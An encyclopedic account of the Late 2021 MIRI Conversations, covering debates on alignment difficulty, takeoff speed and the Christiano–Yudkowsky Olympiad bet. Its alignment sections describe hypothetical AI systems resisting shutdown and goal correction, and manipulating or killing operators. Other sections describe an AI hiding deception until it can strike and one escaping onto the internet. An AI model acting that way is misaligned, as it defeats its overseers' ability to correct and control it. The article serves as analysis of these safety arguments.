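# The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations: how they were published, received and answered

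## How the conversations were held, edited and published

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chatroom transcripts in which about a dozen people argue over how hard advanced artificial intelligence will be to control and how suddenly it will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted the talks in autumn 2021 and released the logs between November 2021 and February 2022. Most of the replies appeared on LessWrong, a public discussion forum. Two terms appear in all of the logs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and reason across about as many domains as people can. Alignment means getting such a machine to pursue the goals its makers intend.

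Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, took part in every log. His main opponents were Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had moved to OpenAI by the time the logs were published, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. The Effective Altruism Forum's index of the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, also lists Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Holden Karnofsky, Beth Barnes, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and MIRI's Rob Bensinger joined for parts of the conversations.

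The participants typed their conversations in several channels that MIRI opened on Discord, a chat service, and wrote longer summaries in shared Google documents. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, which began on 5 September 2021. He kept time (ninety minutes, a break, then another stretch), suggested where the real disagreement might lie, and invited comments from people reading live. The last exchange, between Christiano and Yudkowsky, ended on 27 November, after the first logs had been published.

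MIRI summarised Yudkowsky's view that September as "incredibly grim". He thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising research idea likely to change that. When Ngo asked what he hoped to convey by publishing the conversations, Yudkowsky answered that he did not know whether it would help, but that trying seemed better than saying nothing. Ngo's objections had been going around for some time, and Soares wanted someone to argue them out explicitly.

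MIRI had also yet to answer "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano's February 2018 essay against the idea that AI would leap from modest to overwhelming power. Fourteen months after it appeared, a LessWrong reader asked where the rebuttals were. Bensinger answered that MIRI still disagreed but had not found the time to write a thorough response. None had appeared by September 2021, when Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond. Yudkowsky did so in the chat on 14 September, quoting the essay passage by passage and typing objections for more than four hours. Christiano joined that evening.

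### Yudkowsky and Ngo: can a useful AI be a safe one?

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a deadline. Once AGI is possible, he expects at best three months to two years in which only a few groups have it. After that, somebody will turn up the power on a system they cannot control. So one of the early groups has to carry out a *pivotal act*: an action, done with the help of an early powerful AI, that stops any later AI from destroying the world. His stock example is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the chips on which AI runs. (He does not propose doing this. The example fixes how much power the job takes, and he says the act he really has in mind would be easier to align.)

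If people could perform such an act unaided, they could do it now. Yudkowsky sees no such act, so he thinks the AI must find plans that humans cannot. He uses the word *consequentialism*, which in ethics names a theory of right and wrong, for the property of searching over possible futures and steering towards ones that score highly. A process or plan can have this property without a mind. He asked Ngo to imagine a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. Outputs that kill the programmers would serve that end, whether or not the machine thinks. On this view the danger comes from the strength of the search, so calling the system an adviser does not remove it.

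Ngo doubted that intelligence and agency were so tightly linked. He thought people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and pursuing them over long periods. He argued that human brains evolved through a process that rewarded seeking power: our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment, compete with each other, and relearn almost everything each generation because genes carry so little knowledge. An AI trained on mathematics or science would face none of those pressures. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already do some reasoning and had very little agency. So perhaps AIs could make breakthroughs in alignment research before anyone built the kind that seizes power.

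Yudkowsky conceded that a superhuman theorem-prover might well be possible without dangerous goals, and said that if one machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would switch to that research at once. But he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proofs. He thought alignment research was a far worse task to give an AI, because it would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail. He compared the problem to training a system to drive red cars superbly but be unable to drive blue ones. Someone with enough mastery might build such a system, but ordinary training would not produce it because the two skills are nearly the same.

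Ngo proposed a narrower case, a planner that only answers hypothetical questions and never acts. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but said that giving it the real world as its hypothetical would turn it back into the dangerous system without any internal change. Ngo asked whether training could at least shift the planner's effort so that 99% went to the problem and 1% to manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system that designs nanotechnology spends 1% of its effort on how to kill the operators, that is lethal.

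Soares gave the clearest statement of Yudkowsky's side in notes dated 12 September, using what Yudkowsky called a "GOOD ANALOGY." He compared a plan that can force history into a narrow band to a laser that must hit a small, distant target. The plan has to stay on course whatever happens, so it needs ways to refocus when there is fog and redirect when there are mirrors. If the operators try to shut the AI down, that acts on the plan like fog, and if they try to change its goal, that acts like a mirror. People who want *corrigibility*, an AI's readiness to let them correct it or shut it down, are therefore asking for a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause themselves.

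The analogy explains why corrigibility might be hard to get in a laser-like planner, but it doesn't establish that anyone needs such a planner. Soares saw this, and guessed that Ngo would accept most of the argument but deny that saving the world requires one, given how far systems like GPT-3 and AlphaFold (DeepMind's protein-structure program) had got on what Yudkowsky called shallow patterns. Much therefore depends on which acts would count as pivotal, the question Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about least. Ngo floated close monitoring of all AGI projects, so that the US and China could work together without fear of a secret race, and demonstrations of risk alarming enough to make world leaders hold back progress. Yudkowsky said that monitoring strict enough to work was politically unrealistic, and he called the demonstrations superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing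 to try to align. Ngo then returned the discussion to cognition, where he thought they both had more to offer.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano: how fast?

The second dispute concerns *takeoff*, which the research group AI Impacts describes as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. AI's impact grows continuously over years in a soft takeoff and jumps in a hard takeoff.

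Christiano's essay gives a test for telling them apart. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it must grow by about 19% a year. Christiano therefore expects several years of growth far outside modern experience, visible to everybody, before growth becomes even faster.

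Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expects AI systems to get steadily more useful in each domain until they double the speed of AI research as a whole, counting all the real bottlenecks. The next doubling might then take six months and the one after that three. Progress would eventually become very fast, but AI would overtake human researchers earlier, when it was about as fast as they are. He asked why that would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. He also argued that sudden leaps are possible in neglected problems, and he doesn't expect AI to be neglected by then. He put AI research spending in 2021 at around $10 billion a year and imagined it reaching trillions. A single team would not find it easy to jump ahead of an industry that large.

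Yudkowsky thought the essay wrongly inferred smooth impact from smooth technological progress. A system may contain nineteen of the twenty ideas behind a later one and have nowhere near 95% of its effect. A nuclear pile's reaction dies down if its neutrons multiply by 0.999 at each step, but runs away if they multiply by 1.001. His favourite example was that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had already answered this example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be, so he expected them to pick up the useful intermediate stages that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky still thinks the jump from chimpanzees to humans shows that a small design change *can* unlock a huge range of abilities, whether evolution or people make it.

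He also doubted that the early stages would show up in the economy, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour saves little time if approval takes most of a year. In Yudkowsky's mainline (the course of events he treats as most likely and reasons from), growth stays near 5% a year until an AI can bypass human institutions altogether, and then everyone dies within seconds.

The two positions are closer than their labels suggest. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people first refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. The harder problem was finding a prediction that could test their views in advance. Christiano offered bets on 2025 almost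 as soon as he joined the conversation. Yudkowsky was more confident about what happens after AI far surpasses the human level, and he complained that he could not tell which concrete events Christiano's view ruled out.

### From chat channel to published log

Bensinger did most of the work of turning the channels into posts and published them under Ngo's and Yudkowsky's names. He acknowledged in *2021 MIRI Conversations* that Matthew Graves helped with much of the formatting.

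Bensinger and his helpers edited the conversations lightly. They corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, broke up long paragraphs, and added the figures and links that speakers had referred to. Where messages had overlapped, the editors moved some of them so that answers followed questions, and marked the moves with extra timestamps. They sometimes joined the logs of a conversation that had moved between channels. By their own account, they cut nothing of substance and removed only the names of people who did not wish to appear. Soares had offered to remove politically sensitive passages if that would let the debaters speak more freely. Yudkowsky preferred to "dance around things", because cuts would make the rest of the debate harder to follow. A chat from early September, which MIRI released just before the series, had stricter terms. It was partly redacted, and everyone except Yudkowsky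 was anonymous by default.

The posts also include summaries that Ngo wrote in a Google document after each of the first two sessions, with Yudkowsky's corrections beside them. For example, Ngo wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", and Yudkowsky objected that this was a prediction of certain failure, when he meant only that the field was not on course. A colour key at the top of the first log distinguishes the main speakers' chat, other people's chat, document text and inline comments. The key for the last log, between Shah and Yudkowsky, adds colours for emails and follow-ups. Some comments were written much later than the chat around them. Yudkowsky added several in November, including prefatory notes on the format and on how to summarise him, and these are dated separately.

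MIRI left the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw" to give a relatively unfiltered snapshot of the debates. It published them on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, the Effective Altruism Forum and its own blog. Most also have audio versions.

The first log came out on 15 November 2021 and the next on 18 November. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) listed eight logs. Ngo's write-up of his own views was also on MIRI's blog by then, although MIRI later announced it with the final batch, which was complete by 28 February 2022. In the table, the first two release dates are exact and the others are the latest possible dates.

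| Part | Speakers and subject | Held (2021) | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ngo, Yudkowsky: alignment difficulty | 5–12 Sept | 15 Nov 2021 |
| One | Ngo, Yudkowsky: growth in AI capabilities | 14 Sept | 18 Nov 2021 |
| One | Yudkowsky, Christiano: takeoff | 14–15 Sept | 31 Dec 2021 |
| One | Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky: how an AGI would think | 18–20 Sept | 31 Dec 2021 |
| Two | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky: AI progress | 20–21 Sept | 31 Dec 2021 |
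| Two | Shulman, Yudkowsky: AI progress | 21–22 Sept | 31 Dec 2021 |
| Two | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky: early prototypes, concrete predictions | 22–24 Sept | 31 Dec 2021 |
| Two | Larger group: technology forecasting | 23 Sept–2 Oct | 31 Dec 2021 |
| Three | Ngo's write-up, with replies | 25 Sept | 31 Dec 2021 |
| Three | Ngo, Yudkowsky: scientific reasoning, pivotal acts | 4 Oct | 28 Feb 2022 |
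| Three | Christiano, Yudkowsky: predictions, human intelligence | 19 Oct–27 Nov | 28 Feb 2022 |
| Three | Shah, Yudkowsky: alignment failures | 6–14 Nov | 28 Feb 2022 |

Part Two also includes a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky criticizes biology-based forecasts of AGI, and Karnofsky's reply to it. Part Three ends with an open question session on LessWrong, scheduled for 2 March 2022.

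## What readers disputed in the comments, and the bet that followed

Readers argued at length in the comments on the logs, and Ngo, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shah joined them. They kept asking what events could show whose theory was right.

### Does a deep theory owe anyone a prediction?

Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism relies on expected utility theory, the mathematics of making choices based on how likely each outcome is and how much one wants it. He thinks anything good at getting results must roughly fit this pattern. In the log on growth in AI capabilities, Ngo had asked what the theory predicted in advance, and he hadn't been satisfied with the answers.

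Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newtonian gravity as the same kind of theory. Newton's theory is a claim about the world, and it earned trust by predicting Neptune, while probability theory is no less respected for lacking such a prediction. He imagined someone asking Newton to prove the worth of calculus by making something valuable with it, when the proper question was whether the planets move as the equations describe. Ngo, he argued, should likewise ask how anyone knows that real AI systems will end up close to the abstraction.

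Ngo thought the first question was whether the abstraction made sense at all. When Yudkowsky told him that consequentialism implied some fact, he felt as unable to check the claim as he would if George Soros told him that the fact followed from Soros's theory of reflexivity. One could also say that fluid dynamics explains the economy, since money flows. Ngo wanted advance predictions because they help to separate "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". He would have preferred a full explanation, and asked for predictions as a backup.

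Yudkowsky is right that nobody tests a theorem by waiting for events. But his pessimism depends both on the theorems and on the claim that training on hard tasks will produce systems close enough to the ideal that they resist correction. That claim could be false even if all the mathematics is sound, as he concedes in his rephrased question. So Ngo was entitled to ask for evidence about it, though a forecast is only one kind of evidence.

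A commenter named dxu defended Yudkowsky by pointing to thermodynamics. Its laws follow from more basic physics, and a person who has understood the derivation doesn't need a new prediction to believe them. dxu thought a critic has to do things "the hard way", by finding a specific way AI departs from the theory and then showing that the departure matters. Ngo answered that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong person. By that standard, he said, he would have to accept every grand theory linking AGI to capitalism, symbolic logic or cultural evolution until he had refuted it. Ngo seems to have the stronger argument for anyone but Yudkowsky, because the derivation of thermodynamics is in textbooks, whereas Yudkowsky had said in the first log that he'd had little luck explaining his deeper model to anybody.

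Another commenter, John, did supply a prediction. Bacteria can often turn one nutrient into another and back again, and running both reactions at once would waste energy. Expected utility theory generalises this to predict that, at any moment, it should be possible to give every chemical in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. John had seen no data on this. If biologists found an exception, John would expect them to discover some overlooked benefit to the cell. If they looked and found none, John would count the exception as strong evidence against the theory.

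Ngo called this very useful, and thought that collecting more such examples was among the most promising ways to close the gap. Such examples are a fair test of whether evolved things use resources efficiently, but they wouldn't show that an efficient system resists its operators. John also distinguished the two ideas, saying that a system can use resources coherently without steering towards a goal, and can steer towards a goal wastefully if it has resources to spare.

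One reader who shared most of Yudkowsky's intuitions objected that some people care less about how the world turns out than about whom they help and respect, and that these people accept correction fairly readily. If that is a natural way for a mind to be, the reader argued, corrigibility may be easier to reach than the theory suggests. Ngo agreed. He added that one of the weakest parts of Yudkowsky's argument was using the gap between John von Neumann and a village idiot to explain why the next step above humans would be so much more consequentialist.

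### Who owed whom a forecast

The thread under the first takeoff log was angrier. Yudkowsky had written about the sort of person who gets "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go-playing program), GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano found this condescending and wrong, because AlphaGo hadn't surprised him and GPT-3 looked much closer to his main forecast than to Yudkowsky's. He said he had joined the debate to get real predictions on record, so that in five years they wouldn't both claim that hindsight favoured them. He again offered to bet, this time on anything Yudkowsky liked.

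Yudkowsky answered that forecasters should get credit for predicting events in advance, not just for being unsurprised afterwards. He credited Anthropic's Dario Amodei with predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3, and invited Christiano to earn the same credit by writing down his view of the next five years. Christiano objected that his forecasts all felt boring to him and that he didn't know how to score one forecaster alone. If Yudkowsky gives five strange events a 20% chance each, Christiano gives each 5%, and none happens, the outcome favors Christiano's forecasts by a factor of (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. But if Yudkowsky never states his 20%, Christiano gets no credit for having been more accurate.

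He also listed areas where he expected to win, including breaks in measurable trends, where AI profits would come from and how far DeepMind was ahead. They traded guesses about romantic chatbots but never agreed on terms for a bet about them. Yudkowsky's impression was that these chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars could drive freely on the roads. Christiano would have been fairly surprised if they reached that figure before self-driving cars earned $10 billion.

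The writer Gwern explained why it was so hard to find terms for a bet. One reader had plotted language models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly they predict text, and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the old trend. Gwern asked what perplexity a model would need in order to hack computers and escape onto the internet, and nobody could answer. Perplexity follows a smooth line, but the abilities people care about appear at unknown points along it. Yudkowsky agreed, and called it a "shell game" to point to smooth underlying trends and then promise that AGI's visible arrival would be smooth too.

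This is a good objection to perplexity as a guide to danger, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who offered to forecast revenue and performance on practical tasks and said Yudkowsky could name another measure if those were the wrong ones. It also creates a problem for Yudkowsky, because if nobody can tell in advance where the jumps will come, his view will rarely yield better predictions than a rival's on any particular question, even if it is true.

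A reader surveyed others on their views before and after reading the log, using a scale from 1 (full agreement with Christiano) to 9 (full agreement with Yudkowsky). Among 35 respondents, the mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7. The scale measured agreement rather than probability, and the respondents were people who had finished the third log of a very long series. Yudkowsky had also done most of the arguing, and one commenter remarked that people predictably move towards whatever they have just read a case for. One respondent whose view hadn't changed found the log "incredibly confusing" and still couldn't state Yudkowsky's model or how it differed from Christiano's.

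The dispute continued after the series ended. Yudkowsky had claimed in the thread that events had favored his views over those of Robin Hanson, the economist with whom he had debated sudden AI takeoff years before. One reader replied that nobody could score such claims, and expanded on this in a May 2022 post, "Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records". A critic pointed out that the same reader had promoted an equally informal list of Yudkowsky's bad predictions. The reader answered that neither list was a track record. That seems right, and it means outsiders could score very little in the logs on either side.

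### How often does technology jump?

Other readers tried to settle the takeoff question from history. In the group log on technology forecasting, Shah had suggested starting from about a 5% chance that a new technology brings a sudden, enormous change, a hypothetical figure meant to illustrate the reasoning. Nuño Sempere replied that in a rough sample of 50 technologies, he had judged that 12 (24%) had plausibly gone through a big discontinuity. AI Impacts had found ten large jumps across 38 trends, but it had looked for trends likely to contain them, so its figure wasn't a base rate.

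Shah accepted 24% as reasonable for a big jump *at some point* in a field's history. He had four reasons to go much lower for AI:

- The dispute is about a jump near human-level intelligence, not anywhere on the curve.
- People have worked on AI for 60 years and with great effort, so they have probably found most of the easy gains.
- Nobody can point to a likely cause, as physicists could with nuclear weapons.
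- The jump in question is far larger than most of those on Sempere's list.

Together these reasons would put his estimate well below 5%, before he allowed for the chance that his whole model was wrong. The first reason alone lowers the estimate a lot. If a field has a 24% chance of one big jump, and the jump is equally likely to fall in any fifth of its history, the chance for a given fifth is just under 5%, so the two figures are consistent.

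Shah also went through Sempere's twelve cases. More people used petroleum after 1850, but he asked whether their ability to heat a house or travel had jumped. He also objected that few people had been trying to build aeroplanes before the Wright brothers, and that the first one changed little. About five cases survived his objections, some provisionally: nuclear weapons, printing, spaceflight, rockets and aluminium. That would bring the rate down to 10%. Another commenter cited data showing that computing power per dollar improved at much the same pace before and after the invention of the modern transistor in 1959. Sempere withdrew one of his explanations, that European printers had inherited Chinese techniques, after a reader pointed out that printing had developed separately in Europe and China.

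So the count depends heavily on what one measures, and a single person made most of the judgments quickly. But better data wouldn't end the argument, because choosing the right historical cases requires first answering the question they were supposed to help with. Bensinger held that once you know you are building something like a new human mind, the record of steam engines and telescopes hardly matters, because general intelligence has already taken over the world once. Karnofsky asked how anyone who reasoned that way could avoid giving more than 5% to every start-up with a plausible story about revolutionising its industry. Shah said his view depended on whether general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do.

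### The Olympiad bet

The angry thread produced the one forecast that both men put numbers on. Christiano had mentioned that theorem-proving might be an important early indicator, and Yudkowsky thought he himself might be the more optimistic of the two about it. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for the world's best school pupils. Yudkowsky said he "would not be surprised at all" if AI conquered it in 2024. Christiano gave that about a 1% chance, and a gold medal by the end of 2025 less than 4%. When someone mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus stood at 8%, Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

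Christiano then went through ten past IMO papers. He could imagine a machine winning gold in two of those years, and thought it would be tough but possible in four and unlikely in the other four. Gold looked much easier than he had expected, because in some years a contestant can win it by solving only four problems. He raised his probability of an AI winning gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem. Early in 2022, he published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to win gold under the contest's time limits in one of the years from 2022 to 2025.

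The stake was one "bit" of credit. A person gains one bit when an event happens that they gave twice the probability a rival did, which means an observer who had trusted them equally should now trust that person twice as much. If the event in this bet didn't happen, Christiano would gain only a factor of 0.92/0.84, about 1.1, or an eighth of a bit. At his original 4%, he would have risked two bits. A commenter thought even doubling was far too strong an update, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

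Christiano said a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would learn little from it about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem-proving, or about extrapolating trends, since there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had first named several things that were more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on that too, but Yudkowsky could hardly collect until the end of the world was near.

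In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of that year's six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Commenters at first disagreed over whether this met the bet's exact terms. A prediction market on the question then resolved to yes, and one commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed they had been met, which won Yudkowsky the bit at stake.

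*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the medals revealed little about how far AI had come. It used difficulty ratings by the US team's coach, which ran from 5 for that year's easiest problem to 50 for the hardest. The five problems the models solved were rated 25 or below, and no model solved the sixth, rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had so many easier problems. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and DeepMind's specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 contest. Epoch AI was, however, impressed by the models' reliability, since each had a single attempt and left no logical gaps.

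Epoch AI was comparing the summer of 2025 with the spring. The bet compared it with 2021, when Christiano thought such a result very unlikely, so he still lost for a real reason. But the easy paper matters here too, because he had worried that a machine with four tries would eventually get an easy paper. A former juror for another elite contest had warned under Christiano's post that a program could score 35 points on a paper like 2015's without coming near its hardest problem. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that both winning systems scored 35 out of 42 in 2025.

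The outcome given a 4% chance therefore did not happen, though it came close. AlphaProof had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but not within the time limits. Chen reported that in July 2026, a year after the window closed, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn full marks, which required solving the hardest problem.

Christiano's loss should move people towards expecting a hard takeoff less than his own figures suggest. He had reasoned that an early gold medal would point to takeoff being limited by engineering effort and social facts "rather than a slow march of smooth ML scaling". But the medals went to language models that had improved step by step over the preceding months, and Epoch AI thought that letting an existing model use more computation on each problem got much of the way to gold. Yudkowsky was closer on the date, but the route looked rather like the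 one Christiano expects AI to take in general. One commenter guessed at the time that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability higher than Yudkowsky's 16%, and Christiano said that this made him uneasy. If many practitioners thought an early gold likelier than Yudkowsky did, it can't be strong evidence for anything peculiar to his theory. By the time the market resolved, one reader admitted to losing track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

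### Theorem-provers without wider goals

The results in mathematics are also relevant to the superhuman theorem-prover discussed in the first log, which Yudkowsky had granted might be possible without dangerous goals. He pictured a system that would memorise a vast number of shallow patterns through self-play and search very deeply, without abstracting mathematics as people do. He said it might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. But Ngo meant a machine that understood mathematics *more* deeply than people do. Yudkowsky told him that he would underestimate how much such understanding shares with other skills, including toolmaking and manipulating people.

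AI mathematics has since gone well past school contests. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI's mathematical abilities after posting a thread in March 2025 that mocked inflated claims for AI. By August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt had conceded that AI could write a paper good enough for a prestigious journal. Litt and Christiano both knew mathematics well, and both underestimated AI's progress when they bet, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that people are overconfident about what AI won't do soon.

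The evidence is much weaker on the point that divided Yudkowsky from Ngo. Ngo can say that machines now do serious mathematics and nobody has had to fight one for control of the world. But Yudkowsky didn't predict otherwise for systems at this stage. He thought a machine at the level of a "village idiot", trained on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and he began to worry at the level of Einstein. He can reply that the 2025 medals went to language models with many other abilities, while AlphaProof, which was built for mathematics, had reached only the silver standard the year before. But developers train language models on text about everything, so a model's ability to both prove theorems and persuade people doesn't show that learning to prove theorems taught it to persuade.

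To tell which view is right, someone would have to train a system almost entirely on mathematics until it was far better than the best human mathematicians, then look for skills and goals that nobody had trained into it. A medal or a published proof wouldn't settle the question, because it shows only that the mathematics was correct.

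## The question session, the summaries and the criticism of the format

Yudkowsky expected many readers to misunderstand his side's claims. On 6 November 2021, nine days before the first log came out, he wrote two notes that now appear at the top of it.

Yudkowsky admitted that he and Ngo had come to the debate with different plans. He had guessed where Ngo would get stuck and wanted to make points about those places, while Ngo had questions. When Yudkowsky reread the log, he thought he looked evasive, though he believed he had often answered the questions later on. He wrote that it would have looked better if both men had stated their positions first, or if he had kept to answering Ngo.

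Minutes into their conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what types of AI he was thinking of when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky began by explaining that people who think alignment is easy usually have some procedure in mind and have missed a hard step in it, so he tends to look for that step. Ngo replied that he had no particular procedure in mind and was unsure how hard the problem would be.

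In the other note, Yudkowsky asked people summarizing his views not to write that his "MAIN idea" was this or that, because what he says depends on what the other person already finds obvious. He used to have to argue that superintelligence was possible at all, and now most people close to Open Philanthropy get stuck on other things. He suggested replacement phrases, such as saying that he sketched a hypothetical in a conversation in September 2021 instead of "Eliezer's main scenario for this is". That way, writers report what they saw instead of guessing, often wrongly, what he thinks.

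This is a reasonable request, but anyone who shortens a long debate has to leave things out. To do that well, they need to know which arguments matter most.

### Shah's summary, before and after

Shah ran into this difficulty on the day Yudkowsky wrote the notes. Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, had emailed both debaters a draft summary to check. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), includes the emails.

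Shah's draft referred to Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky objected that he had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions. Shah agreed to change the phrase but asked how much the argument mattered. He said that refuting it would change a great deal if it was the main argument with some emphases chosen for Ngo, but almost nothing if it was one of several independent reasons for pessimism. Shah wanted to know what the main argument was, if there was one, and thought his readers would too. The log contains no reply. In the newsletter's audio edition of 23 January 2022, Shah (2022) wrote only "His argument in this dialogue", which is accurate but doesn't tell readers whether refuting the argument should change Yudkowsky's mind.

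The debaters' other corrections changed the substance more:

| Shah's draft | Objection | As issued |
|---|---|---|
| We should expect catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the goals of an AI's plans | Yudkowsky doesn't divide the problem up like that, and won't rule out other solutions in advance | We should expect catastrophe "by default" |
| Yudkowsky finds it plausible but unlikely that narrow AI could do alignment research better than people | Yudkowsky finds it not plausible at all, because the work itself is dangerous | AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly dangerous already |
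| Ngo is talking about "narrow AI" | Ngo means any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including general ones that only answer questions | Ngo's wider description |
| Narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans | Ngo thinks plenty of people would use it destructively | Shah cut the claim |
| A plan can be dangerous even if no "agent" wanted its goal | Yudkowsky finds the idea confused and would never put it that way | Shah cut the clause about agents |

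Shah had a reason for writing "plausible". Yudkowsky had described a version of Ngo's idea as "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles", and Shah had taken the adjective without giving enough weight to the noun. Yudkowsky now compared asking for a safely weak system that does world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water". Ngo then had to ask whether Yudkowsky was rejecting the argument or Shah's account of it. (He was rejecting the argument.)

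Shah asked whether he should also change an earlier sentence, which said that training does not constrain the goals an AI's plans are aimed at. That sentence divided the problem in the way Yudkowsky had just disowned, so it probably should have been changed, but it stayed in. After both debaters had gone through the draft, Shah still explained Yudkowsky's view partly in terms that Yudkowsky didn't use.

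Shah's opinion hardly changed between the versions. He agreed with Yudkowsky that consequentialist reasoning is frightening and that high-impact plans need it. But he thought many imperfect safeguards would raise the level of intelligence at which things go fatally wrong, perhaps enough for a pivotal act to happen first. For example, if an AI only states its plans, a fatal plan has to be complicated enough to fool the people who carry it out. He wished the participants had spent longer discussing whether an AI that isn't frightening could do better alignment research than people, which seemed to him a major crux.

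Shah thought Yudkowsky and Christiano were "mostly talking past each other" in the takeoff debate, so he listed the ideas behind each view separately and left out their replies. One idea on the sudden side was that an AI able to hide only 95% of its deceptive activities won't attempt any, and will strike only once it can hide all of them. One idea on the gradual side was that poor coding assistants come before good ones, so by the time good ones arrive, people are already working hard on them and progress is fairly smooth. Shah believed everything on both lists to some degree, and wasn't sure that either man would strongly reject any of it. If he was right, neither man had yet spelled out their real disagreement.

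### The question session

MIRI opened the page for the closing question session on 28 February 2022. Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah were most likely to answer questions on 2 March. The page drew almost 200 comments.

A reader called Vaniver said that Yudkowsky seemed to speak from his mainline, a single picture of the future, while other people often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd", as if they had checked each sentence without fitting it into an overall picture. Vaniver asked whether the difference was in how they thought or only in how they talked, or whether Yudkowsky's picture was narrower than it looked and he was just more confident in it.

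Christiano said he also had a complete picture, but that it consisted of many possible worlds, and he answered questions with probabilities. He thought it covered more questions than Yudkowsky's did, since Yudkowsky sometimes gave up on a question by saying that the future is hard to predict. Shah, more bluntly, couldn't see why anyone should have a mainline about something as uncertain as the future of AI, though he would happily say that the pavement will be wet if it rains. In his view, an ideal reasoner keeps a list of hypotheses and shifts weight between them as evidence comes in. Keeping one hypothesis and asking what it implies seemed to him "so obviously a bad way to reason" that he suspected he had misunderstood.

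Soares answered with an example about numbers. Nobody can picture every number, so people keep track of properties instead, such as some numbers being odd and some even. This shortcut is useful, but someone who relies on it can forget which properties exclude each other and claim to be picturing a number that is both odd and even. To support the claim, they would have to name a single number that is both, and on trying they would find that none exists. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd isn't enough. Soares thought hardly anyone with a hopeful view of AGI visibly tried to do the equivalent for their view, and he asked Shah to describe one hopeful world in full detail the next time he talked to Yudkowsky.

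Yudkowsky had made the same accusation in his chat with Shah. As Shah and Yudkowsky recorded it, he thought optimists describe a helpful AI so vaguely that its properties can shift. They briefly imagine it handing over the recipe for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is.

Probabilities alone don't prevent this mistake. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI will be strong enough to save the world in time and a 40% chance that it will be safe enough to use. These add up to less than 100%, so both figures could be right even if there is no possible world in which AI is both strong enough and safe enough. One detailed example would show that there is such a world. Another commenter explained that mathematicians also look for a single object that satisfies all their conditions before they start proving things, and that the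 example needn't be likely.

Shah accepted that this was very useful, but said he wouldn't call it having a mainline. He seems right, because Soares was asking for a consistency check, which anyone considering a range of possibilities can run, whereas Vaniver had asked why people don't speak from a single picture of what will happen. Shah also pointed out that he had answered every request for concreteness in his debate with Yudkowsky, and that doing so had a drawback. Yudkowsky had wanted so much detail about one proposal, in which AIs debate each other in ordinary language, that Shah ended up describing a "stupidly inefficient" version he didn't expect anyone to build.

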